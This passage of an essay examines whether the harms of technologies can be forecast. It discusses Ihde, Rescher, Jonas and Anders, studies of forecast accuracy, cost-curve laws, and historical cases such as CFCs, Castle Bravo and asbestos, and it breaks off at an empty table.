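Ihde calls this an antinomy, a conflict between two demands that both seem justified. He compares philosophers who arrive after the harm to the wartime ambulance corps in which Ernest Hemingway served, which treated casualties but had no say in strategy. Ihde wants philosophers to join research teams early, but the antinomy is most severe at that stage because they do not yet know what the problems will be.

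Ihde admits that philosophers on research teams have so far made few forecasts and contributed little to normative questions. His main example is Hubert Dreyfus, whom the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired to assess early work on artificial intelligence. Dreyfus's criticisms eventually influenced some designers, but Ihde says Dreyfus had in effect predicted that "Big Blue" (presumably IBM's chess computer Deep Blue) was impossible.

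Premise 2 is true, but it does not show that use is unpredictable. A forecaster can study a device's physical properties, its likely users and the history of similar devices without relying on the designer's intentions. Each of Ihde's uses for a hammer follows from its being hard, heavy and easy to hold, or from people's habit of displaying things. Anyone could have predicted that some hammers would become weapons, though not which ones. The e-mail case is harder. A forecaster could have expected chain letters, since people already sent them by post, but computer viruses had no such obvious precedent in office mail.

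Ihde also limits his claim by accepting that, although a technology can develop along several paths, its properties partly determine which ones. Lenses led to both telescopes and microscopes, and so to the study of very distant and very small things. But optics was confined to visible light, and did not by itself lead to today's astronomy, which uses everything from gamma rays to radio waves.

His evidence for unexpected effects comes largely from *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), by the historian Edward Tenner, but some of the effects in the book were easier to foresee than others. In Philadelphia, automatic burglar alarms produced 157,000 calls to the police over three years, of which only 3,000 were real. The false alarms took up the equivalent of 58 full-time officers, and so may have increased crime elsewhere. Predicting this would have required knowing how many people would buy alarms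 and how often they would set them off by mistake. Another of Tenner's cases is air-conditioned subway cars, which release so much heat onto the platforms that a passenger who waits ten minutes for a ten-minute ride may end up hotter overall. An engineer could have predicted the release of heat, even if the designers didn't intend it, because an air conditioner works by moving heat from one place to another.

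Multistability therefore makes it hard to predict how people will use a device, and so how many people it will harm. It is much less of an obstacle to predicting harms that are determined by physics or chemistry. A given dose of X-rays damages tissue in the same way in a hospital as in a shoe shop, and lead is poisonous in both paint and petrol. If someone has tested a substance, a toxicologist can say what a given amount would do to future customers without knowing anything about them.

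### Forecasts that change what they describe

The fourth argument depends on publication. Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher who advised RAND, discussed it in the 1960s as one of the main difficulties in predicting human affairs (Rescher, in *The Future as an Object of Research*). It has three steps:

1. People who learn of a forecast about their behaviour may change that behaviour.
2. The change may make the forecast false, or make it true when it would otherwise have been false.
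3. Therefore a forecaster who publishes cannot treat the forecast as having no effect on the outcome.

Rescher describes how a prediction can make itself false or true. If someone predicts a harm, people may prevent it. If a prominent scientist says that a problem will be important in future research, other scientists may start working on it and make the prediction come true. Election forecasts can have either effect, because voters may support the likely winner or rally behind the rival.

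McDonough applies the argument to Marx, who described what was wrong with capitalism and so gave capitalists a chance to fix it before the workers revolted. Historians would have to establish how many reformers acted for that reason, but the example shows that a theory can affect the society it describes. The Underground Thomist, a blog, points out that this problem would remain even if everything people do had a prior cause, because the prediction would become one of the causes.

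Forecasters can sometimes allow for the reaction, and Rescher refers to work on this by the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that she loses half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If *p* is the published forecast, her actual share is 60 − 0.5(*p* − 50). A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would then get 55%, but a forecast of about 56.7% would come true. Such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the vote changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. To find it, though, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react.

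The reaction to a forecast of technological harm may not be smooth. Suppose that a new chemical would kill 1,000 people if sold, and that a regulator will ban it if the official forecast is more than 100 deaths. If the forecast is above 100, the regulator bans the chemical and nobody dies. If it is 100 or fewer, the chemical goes on sale and 1,000 people die. No published forecast can be correct, but 1,000 is clearly the best one to publish, because it leads to a ban that saves lives.

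The forecaster can avoid this problem by making the forecast conditional: "If people sell this chemical, 1,000 will die." This remains true after the ban, but nobody can check it directly, and people who see no deaths may conclude that the warning was exaggerated. A simple count of correct forecasts would also penalise the most useful warnings.

Reflexivity does not affect every forecast. A private estimate can't change the behaviour of people who never hear of it. Published warnings often change little, as when British radiologists largely ignored their society's 1915 code of practice. Publishing a forecast also doesn't change how poisonous a chemical is. The argument is strongest where people have a reason to defeat the forecast. If a security team announces which computer attacks it expects, attackers may choose different ones. MacIntyre describes a similar regress, in which each side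 tries to predict what the other will predict about it.

### Predictability as a matter of degree

Each of these arguments excludes some forecasts and permits others. Rescher's account of prediction helps explain why. He holds that chance has more influence in scientific discovery than in the study of populations, and more in politics than in either. In his later book *Predicting the Future*, he likewise holds that much of what people want to know about the future is unpredictable, but that a great deal of successful prediction is possible, especially in medicine, meteorology and engineering.

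Rescher also distinguishes generic from specific prediction. A generic prediction is that a type of event can or will happen, and a specific one is that it will happen in a particular case. For example, people understand why fashions change and can be confident that they will, but usually cannot predict the next one. Similarly, the Stone Age forecaster could predict a better way of moving loads but not the wheel. The prediction that somebody will use a hammer as a weapon is also generic.

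Part of the difficulty may also be temporary. Rescher attributed the relative success of economic forecasting in the United States to the large amounts of data that government agencies had collected, and he proposed annual reports on society and on science and technology to give other forecasters similar data. He thought the study of how values change was especially undeveloped. Forecasters could not predict the content of an idea that nobody has had from any amount of data, but more data might have helped them predict how many people would buy burglar alarms.

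A critic can reply that generic predictions are often too vague to be useful. *Are generic predictions enough?* argues that economics has so far been largely limited to them, and that some economists seem satisfied with this. The prediction that a new drug will have side effects, for example, is almost certainly true, but it is equally true of competing drugs, so it doesn't help a doctor choose between them. The prediction that a drug will probably damage the liver is still generic, since it doesn't identify which patients will be harmed, but doctors can use it to decide which test to order. A forecast can therefore be useful without being specific, provided that it distinguishes between the options someone is choosing from.

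### Ihde's rules for acting without full foresight

Ihde does not think that his antinomy has a solution, but he offers four practical rules for working within it.

Ihde first advises forecasters to avoid utopian and dystopian conclusions. The philosopher Isaac Levi once assured him that ultrasound scans, unlike X-rays, were certain to be totally harmless. A few months later, Ihde sent Levi a report of a Japanese study which suggested that frequent scans might affect the nervous systems of fetuses. Levi had no basis for ruling out harm, although one such study does not establish that ultrasound is dangerous. People in the nineteenth century made the opposite mistake when they feared that the speed of trains would cause heart problems.

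The second rule is to investigate the first signs of harm at once. Ihde's examples are X-rays and tobacco. King James had already noted tobacco's ill effects in the 1600s, but there was still no safety standard for it when Ihde was writing in 1999. None of the four arguments counts against this rule, because it does not require anyone to predict the harm. It does require some way of distinguishing signs of harm, such as a burn on a technician's hand, from fears, such as the worry about the speed of trains. Otherwise people would have had to stop the trains, when the worry was only a reason to examine some passengers.

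The third rule, which Ihde proposes, is to fund several lines of development at once. If nobody knows which technology will turn out badly, it helps to have another one ready. He notes that solar power had improved considerably even with poor funding. Some of the money will go to projects that nobody ends up needing, and Ihde does not say how much to spend on alternatives.

His last rule is to let non-experts and different kinds of users experiment with a design. This responds directly to the designer fallacy, because users may reveal possibilities the designer never considered. A trial with a few hundred people would probably have exposed the problem of false burglar alarms, though it might have missed uses that appear only when millions of people have a device, such as the spread of computer viruses.

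Selinger (2008), in *Normative Judgment and Technoscience*, thinks Ihde's philosophy offers more on normative questions than critics often acknowledge, but may be inadequate for problems such as ecological catastrophe. For example, the rule about first signs works only if those signs appear while people can still prevent most of the damage. Skin burns warned X-ray users in time, at least about the immediate injuries, but a technology whose first visible harm is a catastrophe would give no such warning.

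## How accurate have technology forecasts been?

Researchers have checked old predictions one by one to find out how often forecasters are right in practice, which the four arguments of principle don't settle. The most famous of these predictions come from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations as "very likely" before the end of the century.

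In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific experience in industry and universities to rate each of a hundred forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant the forecast had come true (1 if it was remarkable, 2 if it was good), a 3 meant "not yet", and a 4 or 5 meant it was a mistake. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 met that standard. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business got some of the best ratings, while forecasts of human hibernation and inexpensive missile defence got some of the worst.

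About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about half of those in other fields. Albright's explanation is that these technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Kahn and Wiener were right about 45% of the time in forecasting three decades ahead, but they apparently expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers whether they meant something weaker. He notes that they gave probabilities as high as about 83% to the 25 "less likely" innovations on their second list. They must have thought the hundred on the first list were more likely than that, so he concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

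Some forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, remarks that automated grocery stores had become feasible but people did not want them. He also thinks that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have overestimated change in transport, materials and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics. A forecaster could therefore have been right that computers would spread but underestimated how quickly.

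### Why the scores differ

Later studies used different samples and rules. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined which methods and time horizons give the best results. The project began with 310 verifiable forecasts, and a 2012 extension verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same approach to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and included population, the economy and the environment as well as technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used predictions about military equipment in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel.

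| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | Event happened close to the predicted date (within 30% of the forecast period) | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on six subjects, ten or more years ahead | The same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
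| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 out of 1 |

Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds only if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, so it fails if the event happens in 1995. Kott and Perconti did not penalize early arrival. They asked whether, by 2020, a fully tested system existed, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use in any technologically developed country. They chose this test because armies often do not deploy a new weapon until a war requires it. But their score mostly measures whether forecasters picked feasible technologies, while the 14% is how often forecasters got a distant date roughly right. The two figures are therefore probably not rival estimates of long-range accuracy, although Kott and Perconti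 treat them that way.

Fye and colleagues similarly found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but forecasters who used quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

Mullins also found that forecasters who extended numerical trends did better (48%) than those who relied on expert opinion (16%). But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single study that RAND published in 1964, so the difference may be due more to that study than to the use of expert opinion. The trend forecasts were also mostly about space technology and urban population, for which good data existed.

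In Mullins's sample, long-range forecasts succeeded about as often as short-range ones. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. However, the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so similar success rates do not mean that the forecasts were equally precise.

The studies' findings agree most on which technologies are easier to forecast. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Albright found the same pattern in a list made a generation earlier, and Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti consider the reasons "far from obvious". Albright's explanation, that computing had unusually steady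 trends, would account for at least some of the difference.

### What the samples leave out

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks how accurate a forecast has to be to count as reliable. Researchers can drop such predictions, but then the score describes only the forecasters who were willing to be specific. If they keep them, judges have to interpret them and can be generous or harsh. Albright's judges disagreed most about the ambiguous items.

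Kott and Perconti dropped statements such as "growing role of information". They also deleted qualifications, so that "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available". This could lower the accuracy score, because it treats cautious forecasts as confident ones. Mullins kept most of the forecasts in her study, but reports that 41% of those she verified needed at least moderate interpretation. One, made in 1964, was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. Because the bazooka had existed since 1942, her team assumed they had probably misunderstood the forecast.

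Researchers can also check only the forecasts that survive. People tend to remember predictions that came true. Newspapers praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about 2014, for example, without systematically counting how many were right. The facts needed to check a surviving forecast may also be missing. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess. Forecasters who score themselves add another bias. The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight reports about 67% accuracy for himself and his colleagues, and says the inventor Ray Kurzweil claims 78%. He contrasts these figures with Albright's much lower one.

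None of the four studies counts the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. A forecaster who made three correct predictions in 1890 but did not predict X-rays would therefore have a perfect score. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that this is a serious limitation, and that failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon is as bad as expecting one that never arrives.

It is also unclear how hard the forecasts were. Predicting that the world's population will be above five billion in ten years takes no skill. To measure skill, a researcher needs to compare the forecasts with those of a simple method, such as extending the last few years' trend. Mullins reports that every method did better than an uninformed guess. Muehlhauser, who commissioned her study, does not find the comparison convincing, and he concludes that he has so far learned little from historical forecasts about whether long-range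 forecasting is feasible. He has more confidence in studies designed in advance, such as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's, in which experts gave probabilities for precisely worded questions. But Tetlock's questions were mostly about politics and economics.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Forecasters of cost have better evidence, because they can test a fixed rule on long records of prices. They mostly use one of two rules. Wright's law, which an American aeronautical engineer proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience. If *X* is the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made, the cost of one unit is

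*C* = *aX*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are constants for the technology. Each doubling of total production then lowers the cost by the same percentage. If *b* is 0.32, for example, the fall is about 20%.

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised law is that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, though the percentage differs between technologies.

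The two laws give the same forecast if production grows exponentially. For example, if total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% every year, consistent with Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws and several alternatives on historical data in 2013, and the two laws roughly tied for first place (Farmer and Lafond, *How predictable is technological progress?*, 2015). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

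Wright's law and Moore's law forecast equally well, so their accuracy does not show which is right. The answer matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. Under Wright's law, buying more units makes the technology cheaper sooner, while under Moore's law its cost falls with time anyway, so the government could wait.

Moore's law also may not have been a fully independent forecast. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls it "as much a sustaining ideology as an engineering insight". If chip makers planned their research to keep up with the law, they helped to make it true. But such planning cannot fully explain steady improvement, since Farmer and Lafond find similar trends, mostly much slower, in products such as polystyrene and beer, whose makers had no famous law to follow.

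### How wrong a cost forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how much confidence a forecaster should have in such a trend. They let *y* be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost and assume that it follows a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

Here *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks accumulate because each year's change starts from the previous year's level, so a shock that raises the cost in one year also raises the expected cost in later years.

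The forecaster estimates *μ* from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

1. New shocks will occur in each of the *τ* years. Each adds *K*² to the variance of the error, for a total of *K*²*τ*.
2. The estimate of *μ* is itself uncertain, with variance *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats this mistake every year, so it adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

The variance of the error is therefore *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*). With *K* = 0.1, *τ* = 10 and *m* = 5, this is 0.01 × (10 + 20) = 0.3. The standard deviation is the square root, about 0.55. Since *y* is a logarithm, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the cost by about 1.7.

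That calculation assumes that the forecaster knows *K*. In practice she has to estimate it from the same few years of data, so Farmer and Lafond's full formula multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). With *m* = 5, this doubles the expected squared error and raises the typical error to about 0.77, or a factor of about 2.2.

If the log cost of a technology has been falling by 0.1 a year, the central forecast is that in ten years the technology will cost 37% of what it costs now. An error factor of 2.2 either way gives a range of about 17% to 80%. This range is too wide for a manufacturer to set prices by, but it still gives good reason to expect a cheaper product. Using twenty years of data instead of five would reduce the second kind of error, but no amount of data would remove the first.

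Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past years, using only the data available at the time, and comparing them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to milk. The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts looked, about as the model predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for a tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. They could then attach a probability to a forecast. For instance, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

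One limitation is that the study dropped 13 of its original 66 technologies because they showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. Nuclear electricity was among them. Its cost generally rose, by a factor of two or three, while the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Both technologies were new in the 1950s, and a forecaster then could not have known which would improve enough to be included. The results therefore support forecasts for technologies that have already begun to improve, but are less helpful for predicting which new ones will.

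Even so, trend extrapolation does better than expert opinion. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were consistently too low, by a factor of about three. This suggests that the forecasters were biased and not just unlucky.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Technology assessment was supposed to provide what cost curves cannot, which is information about how a cheap technology will affect people. The United States Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that legislators could consider the consequences of technologies before deciding on them. Before Congress stopped funding it in 1995, the office produced about 750 reports, which generally set out policy options and left the choice to Congress.

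The office was well placed to foresee effects that followed from known physics and engineering. In 1979 its analysts described what nuclear attacks would do to Detroit and Leningrad, and warned that the effects they could not calculate were at least as important as those they could. In 1988 they judged that the software for a proposed missile defence system might well fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. Kahn and Wiener had listed cheap and reasonably effective missile defence as very likely by 2000, so the office's judgement on this subject seems to have been more accurate than theirs.

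However, these examples do not establish a success rate. The nuclear attacks never happened and nobody built the missile defence system as proposed, so both warnings remain untested. Mullins also scored no documents from the office.

Critics charge that technology assessment has shifted from foreseeing effects to following procedures. The criticism has some merit, since practitioners now distinguish kinds of assessment largely by whether parliaments, experts, affected groups or ordinary citizens take part. An agency can hold every required consultation and still miss the main harm. The theologian and physicist Ian Barbour made a harsher complaint, that assessment can become "a one-sided apology for contemporary technology" by people who profit from it.

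But part of the change was deliberate. Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment, in which assessors try to influence a design while engineers are still working on it. They thought it was a mistake to treat a technology as fixed and then predict its impact. If the design is still open, changing it may do more good than forecasting its effects. It is hard to check whether this approach has succeeded, though, just as it is with a warning that people heed.

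### From costs to consequences

Consequences are less regular than costs partly because they depend on how people behave. New Space Economy describes a 2002 review of long-term American energy forecasts, which found that forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often underestimated surprises, including how much more efficiently people would use energy after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. A forecaster could have known how every power station performed and still made that mistake. Inventors have no obvious advantage either. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives wireless telephony as an example of a technology whose success surprised even some of its promoters.

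Researchers have scored a few forecasts of large-scale effects. Mullins counted 7 successes among 24 forecasts about the environment. But a strict count like this can make forecasters look worse than they were. In 1972 one group predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. This counts as a miss, but the forecast was still very useful for most purposes. It was possible because the effect depends on how much fuel people burn in total, whatever they use it for.

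The evidence that forecasts can be accurate is strongest for the cost and performance of technologies that are already improving, provided that forecasters state wide margins of error. Experts have some ability to tell which technologies will eventually exist, especially in computing, but they are poor at predicting decades ahead when those technologies will arrive. The evidence on predicting how technologies will be used is thin and mixed. Kahn and Wiener were right about computers in business, but their forecast of shops without staff had not come true by 2000.

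None of the four studies measures how often forecasters correctly predicted, before people adopted a particular new device, what harm it would do or how it would change people's values. The lack of such data is not evidence that these forecasts are usually wrong, but anyone who claims to make them well, or claims that nobody could, has to argue from individual cases.

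## Does knowledge of catastrophic effects lag behind the power to cause them?

Ihde's rule of investigating the first signs of harm does not help if the first sign is itself a catastrophe. This would be a general problem if people usually gained the power to cause catastrophes before they learned they had it. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, thought modern technology had put humanity in roughly this position.

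### Jonas on power and foresight

Jonas first made the argument in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), a lecture he published the following year, and developed it in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). It can be set out in five steps:

1. In earlier times, the effects people had to answer for were close to them in space and time, so they could act well without knowing much about the distant future.
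2. Modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, last for generations, add to one another and often cannot be reversed.
3. People are responsible for whatever they have the power to affect, so they now have a duty to learn about these distant effects.
4. They cannot fully carry out this duty, because their ability to predict falls short of their technical ability.
5. Therefore they must treat their own ignorance as a reason for restraint.

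Jonas illustrates step 1 with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which people plough the earth and fish the sea every year without exhausting either. He writes that nature's vulnerability was "unsuspected before it began to show itself in damage already done".

Jonas's argument depends mostly on step 4, but he offers little evidence for it. His main reason is that the effects of technology accumulate. Each change alters the conditions for the next, so people keep entering situations in which past experience doesn't help them. That may be true, but people can sometimes work out a danger from physics or chemistry without having experienced anything like it.

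Step 4 can also mean two things. It may mean that people never know all the effects of what they do, which few would deny, or that they learn of the worst effects only after gaining the power to cause them. The second claim is historical, so the dates when people gained such powers and learned of their worst effects can count for or against it. Jonas's conclusion depends partly on the second claim, since ignorance of minor effects is a weak reason for restraint.

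Jonas called restraint the next best thing to wisdom. By 1979 he had a stricter rule, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole. He also wanted decision-makers to give the worse forecast more weight than the better one.

### Anders and von Neumann

Günther Anders, another German philosopher, described a different gap, which he called "Promethean", between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel (Chiarello, 2017, *Do poderio tecnológico ao dever de responsabilidade*). For example, an official may know that a hydrogen bomb would kill a million people but be unable to feel anything proportionate to that number. Anders thought that the sense of responsibility weakens as the effect grows, and disappears once the effect is large enough. Jonas held that greater power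 brings a greater duty, but in Anders's account it makes people less able to recognise that duty.

Anders's remedy was to train the moral imagination, and he thought music showed that people can acquire new feelings. Chiarello objects that both philosophers wanted to hold technology back and gave little thought to reorganising research democratically. Anders's gap can exist even when people know exactly what a weapon will do. Knowing when someone discovered a danger therefore can't confirm or refute his view, but the view may help explain why people fail to act on what they know.

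In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to develop both nuclear weapons and computers, attributed the danger to geography and politics. He argued that industry and armies had grown by operating over ever larger areas, and were reaching the limits of a finite and badly organised planet. He wrote that the crisis did not come from accidents or human errors. Better forecasts would not have removed it, because two governments that fully understood the effects of nuclear war could still have fought one.

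Von Neumann agreed with Jonas that foresight is poor. In his closing passage, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he says that most first guesses about the social effects of technology are wrong. But he did not think restraint was practical. In a passage that Clancy (2024) quotes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, he argues that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any attempt to separate them would break down within about a decade. He asked instead for "patience, flexibility, intelligence". These qualities help only if people have time to adjust after discovering a problem, so his advice also depends on how late the knowledge comes.

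### Harms that people discovered late

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fit Jonas's claim well. American chemists developed them as refrigerants in the late 1920s, when refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs did not burn, were not poisonous in ordinary use and hardly reacted with anything.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that, because almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production.

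People released CFCs for about 45 years before anyone identified the danger. Their stability made them safe in a kitchen but dangerous in the stratosphere, so the tests a careful manufacturer would have run in 1930 would have made them look safe. Even Molina and Rowland's 1974 theory predicted only a gradual thinning of the ozone layer. It did not predict the hole over the pole, which depends on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with them, later pointed out that people had also been lucky. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and if industry had used bromine in its refrigerants instead, the damage might have been severe everywhere before anyone understood it.

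People took almost as long to recognise the danger of nuclear winter. In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze crops far from any target. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads. The findings appeared to justify the Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 warning about effects it could not calculate.

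Physicists had started looking for worldwide effects soon after the war. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earths Atmosphere*, estimated the radioactivity that many explosions would leave in the air. He thought his estimate was good only to a factor of about 20, and suggested that a meteorologist should consider how air mixes between the hemispheres. Radioactivity was a kind of harm that people already associated with the bomb. They also knew that bombed cities burn, but no one connected the smoke with the climate until much later.

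The evidence for nuclear winter is weaker than the evidence about ozone. Nobody has observed a nuclear war on this scale. Some later models gave milder cooling than the 1983 calculations, and others gave cooling that lasted for years. In 1983 people learned only that such a harm might be possible.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the designers understood the relevant theory but used too narrow a model, which left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

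*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the American defence department, suggests that knowledge lagged only partly behind power in this case. Eleven days before the test, the designers sent a message giving an upper limit of about 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". One of the scientists in charge had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives an estimated range of only 4 to 8 megatons, but *Castle Bravo* is probably more reliable on this point because it cites a dated message.

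They also argue that fallout would have reached the islands even if the bomb had performed as expected. Another bomb in the series, of 7 megatons, produced a cloud that rose to 94,000 feet, about as high as Bravo's. At the midnight briefing before the Bravo test, the planners expected no fallout to reach the inhabited atoll of Rongelap because it would take too long to get there. The wind forecast was nearly right, though the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission later blamed a change in the wind. The planners' larger mistake was misjudging where material from the highest part of the cloud would come down. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

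Some of the harm came from choices that had nothing to do with missing knowledge. The planners knew that exploding a bomb on a reef throws up heavy particles that fall nearby. They fired four of the six bombs in the series from barges partly for that reason, but they put Bravo on the reef to get detailed measurements. The weather had been somewhat better on 27 and 28 February, when everything was ready, but their orders did not allow a test before March.

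### Harms that people foresaw

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set off runaway fusion that would burn up the atmosphere. He took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the bomb project, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

The physicists compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy in very hot air with the rate at which electrons in the same air would lose energy as radiation. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region must gain more energy than it loses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists assumed values that would make disaster more likely. The calculated losses were still greater than the gains. A 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of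 Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely at any temperature.

The physicist Emil Konopinski had demonstrated this before the first bomb test in July 1945, and a few hours before the test his colleague Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on the end of the world (*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, 2021). But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the written report left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. The report called for further work because its argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

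Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent finds no basis for such a figure in the report. When he asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large".

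The physicists could investigate this danger in advance because it came from the same nuclear physics they were using to build the bomb. The chemists who developed CFCs had no comparable reason to study the stratosphere.

Scientists also predicted global warming before most of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had been released. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C. In 1979 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences put the figure at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but people have released more than half of all fossil-fuel carbon dioxide since about 1990.

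A defender of Jonas could reply that Arrhenius did not know the warming would be catastrophic. He expected it to take many centuries and thought that people in cold countries would enjoy it. He was right about the mechanism but wrong about the speed and about how later generations would judge the result. But this reply does not explain the decades after 1979. Jonas's remarks on politics explain them better. Elected governments respond to people who can complain, and "the unborn are powerless".

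### Learning late and acting late

*Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects histories of hazards that authorities were slow to control, including Lambert's account of X-rays in the first volume. The histories help to distinguish two delays that Jonas treats as one. The knowledge lag is the time between gaining the power to cause a harm and learning that the harm can occur. The action lag is the time between learning this and acting effectively on it.

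People learned fairly soon that asbestos was harmful, but took a very long time to act on that knowledge. Large-scale mining began in the late 1870s, and a British factory inspector reported the harmful effects of the dust in 1898. In 1955 Richard Doll showed that heavily exposed workers had a high risk of lung cancer. The European Union did not agree on a full ban until 1999.

Doctors began giving diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, and the American drug regulator warned against its use in pregnancy the same year. The harm took decades to discover because it appeared in the next generation. But a trial in 1953 had already found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, so doctors had a good reason to stop prescribing it 18 years before anyone knew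 about the cancer.

| Hazard | When people could cause it | When someone identified it | Main response | Knowledge lag | Action lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
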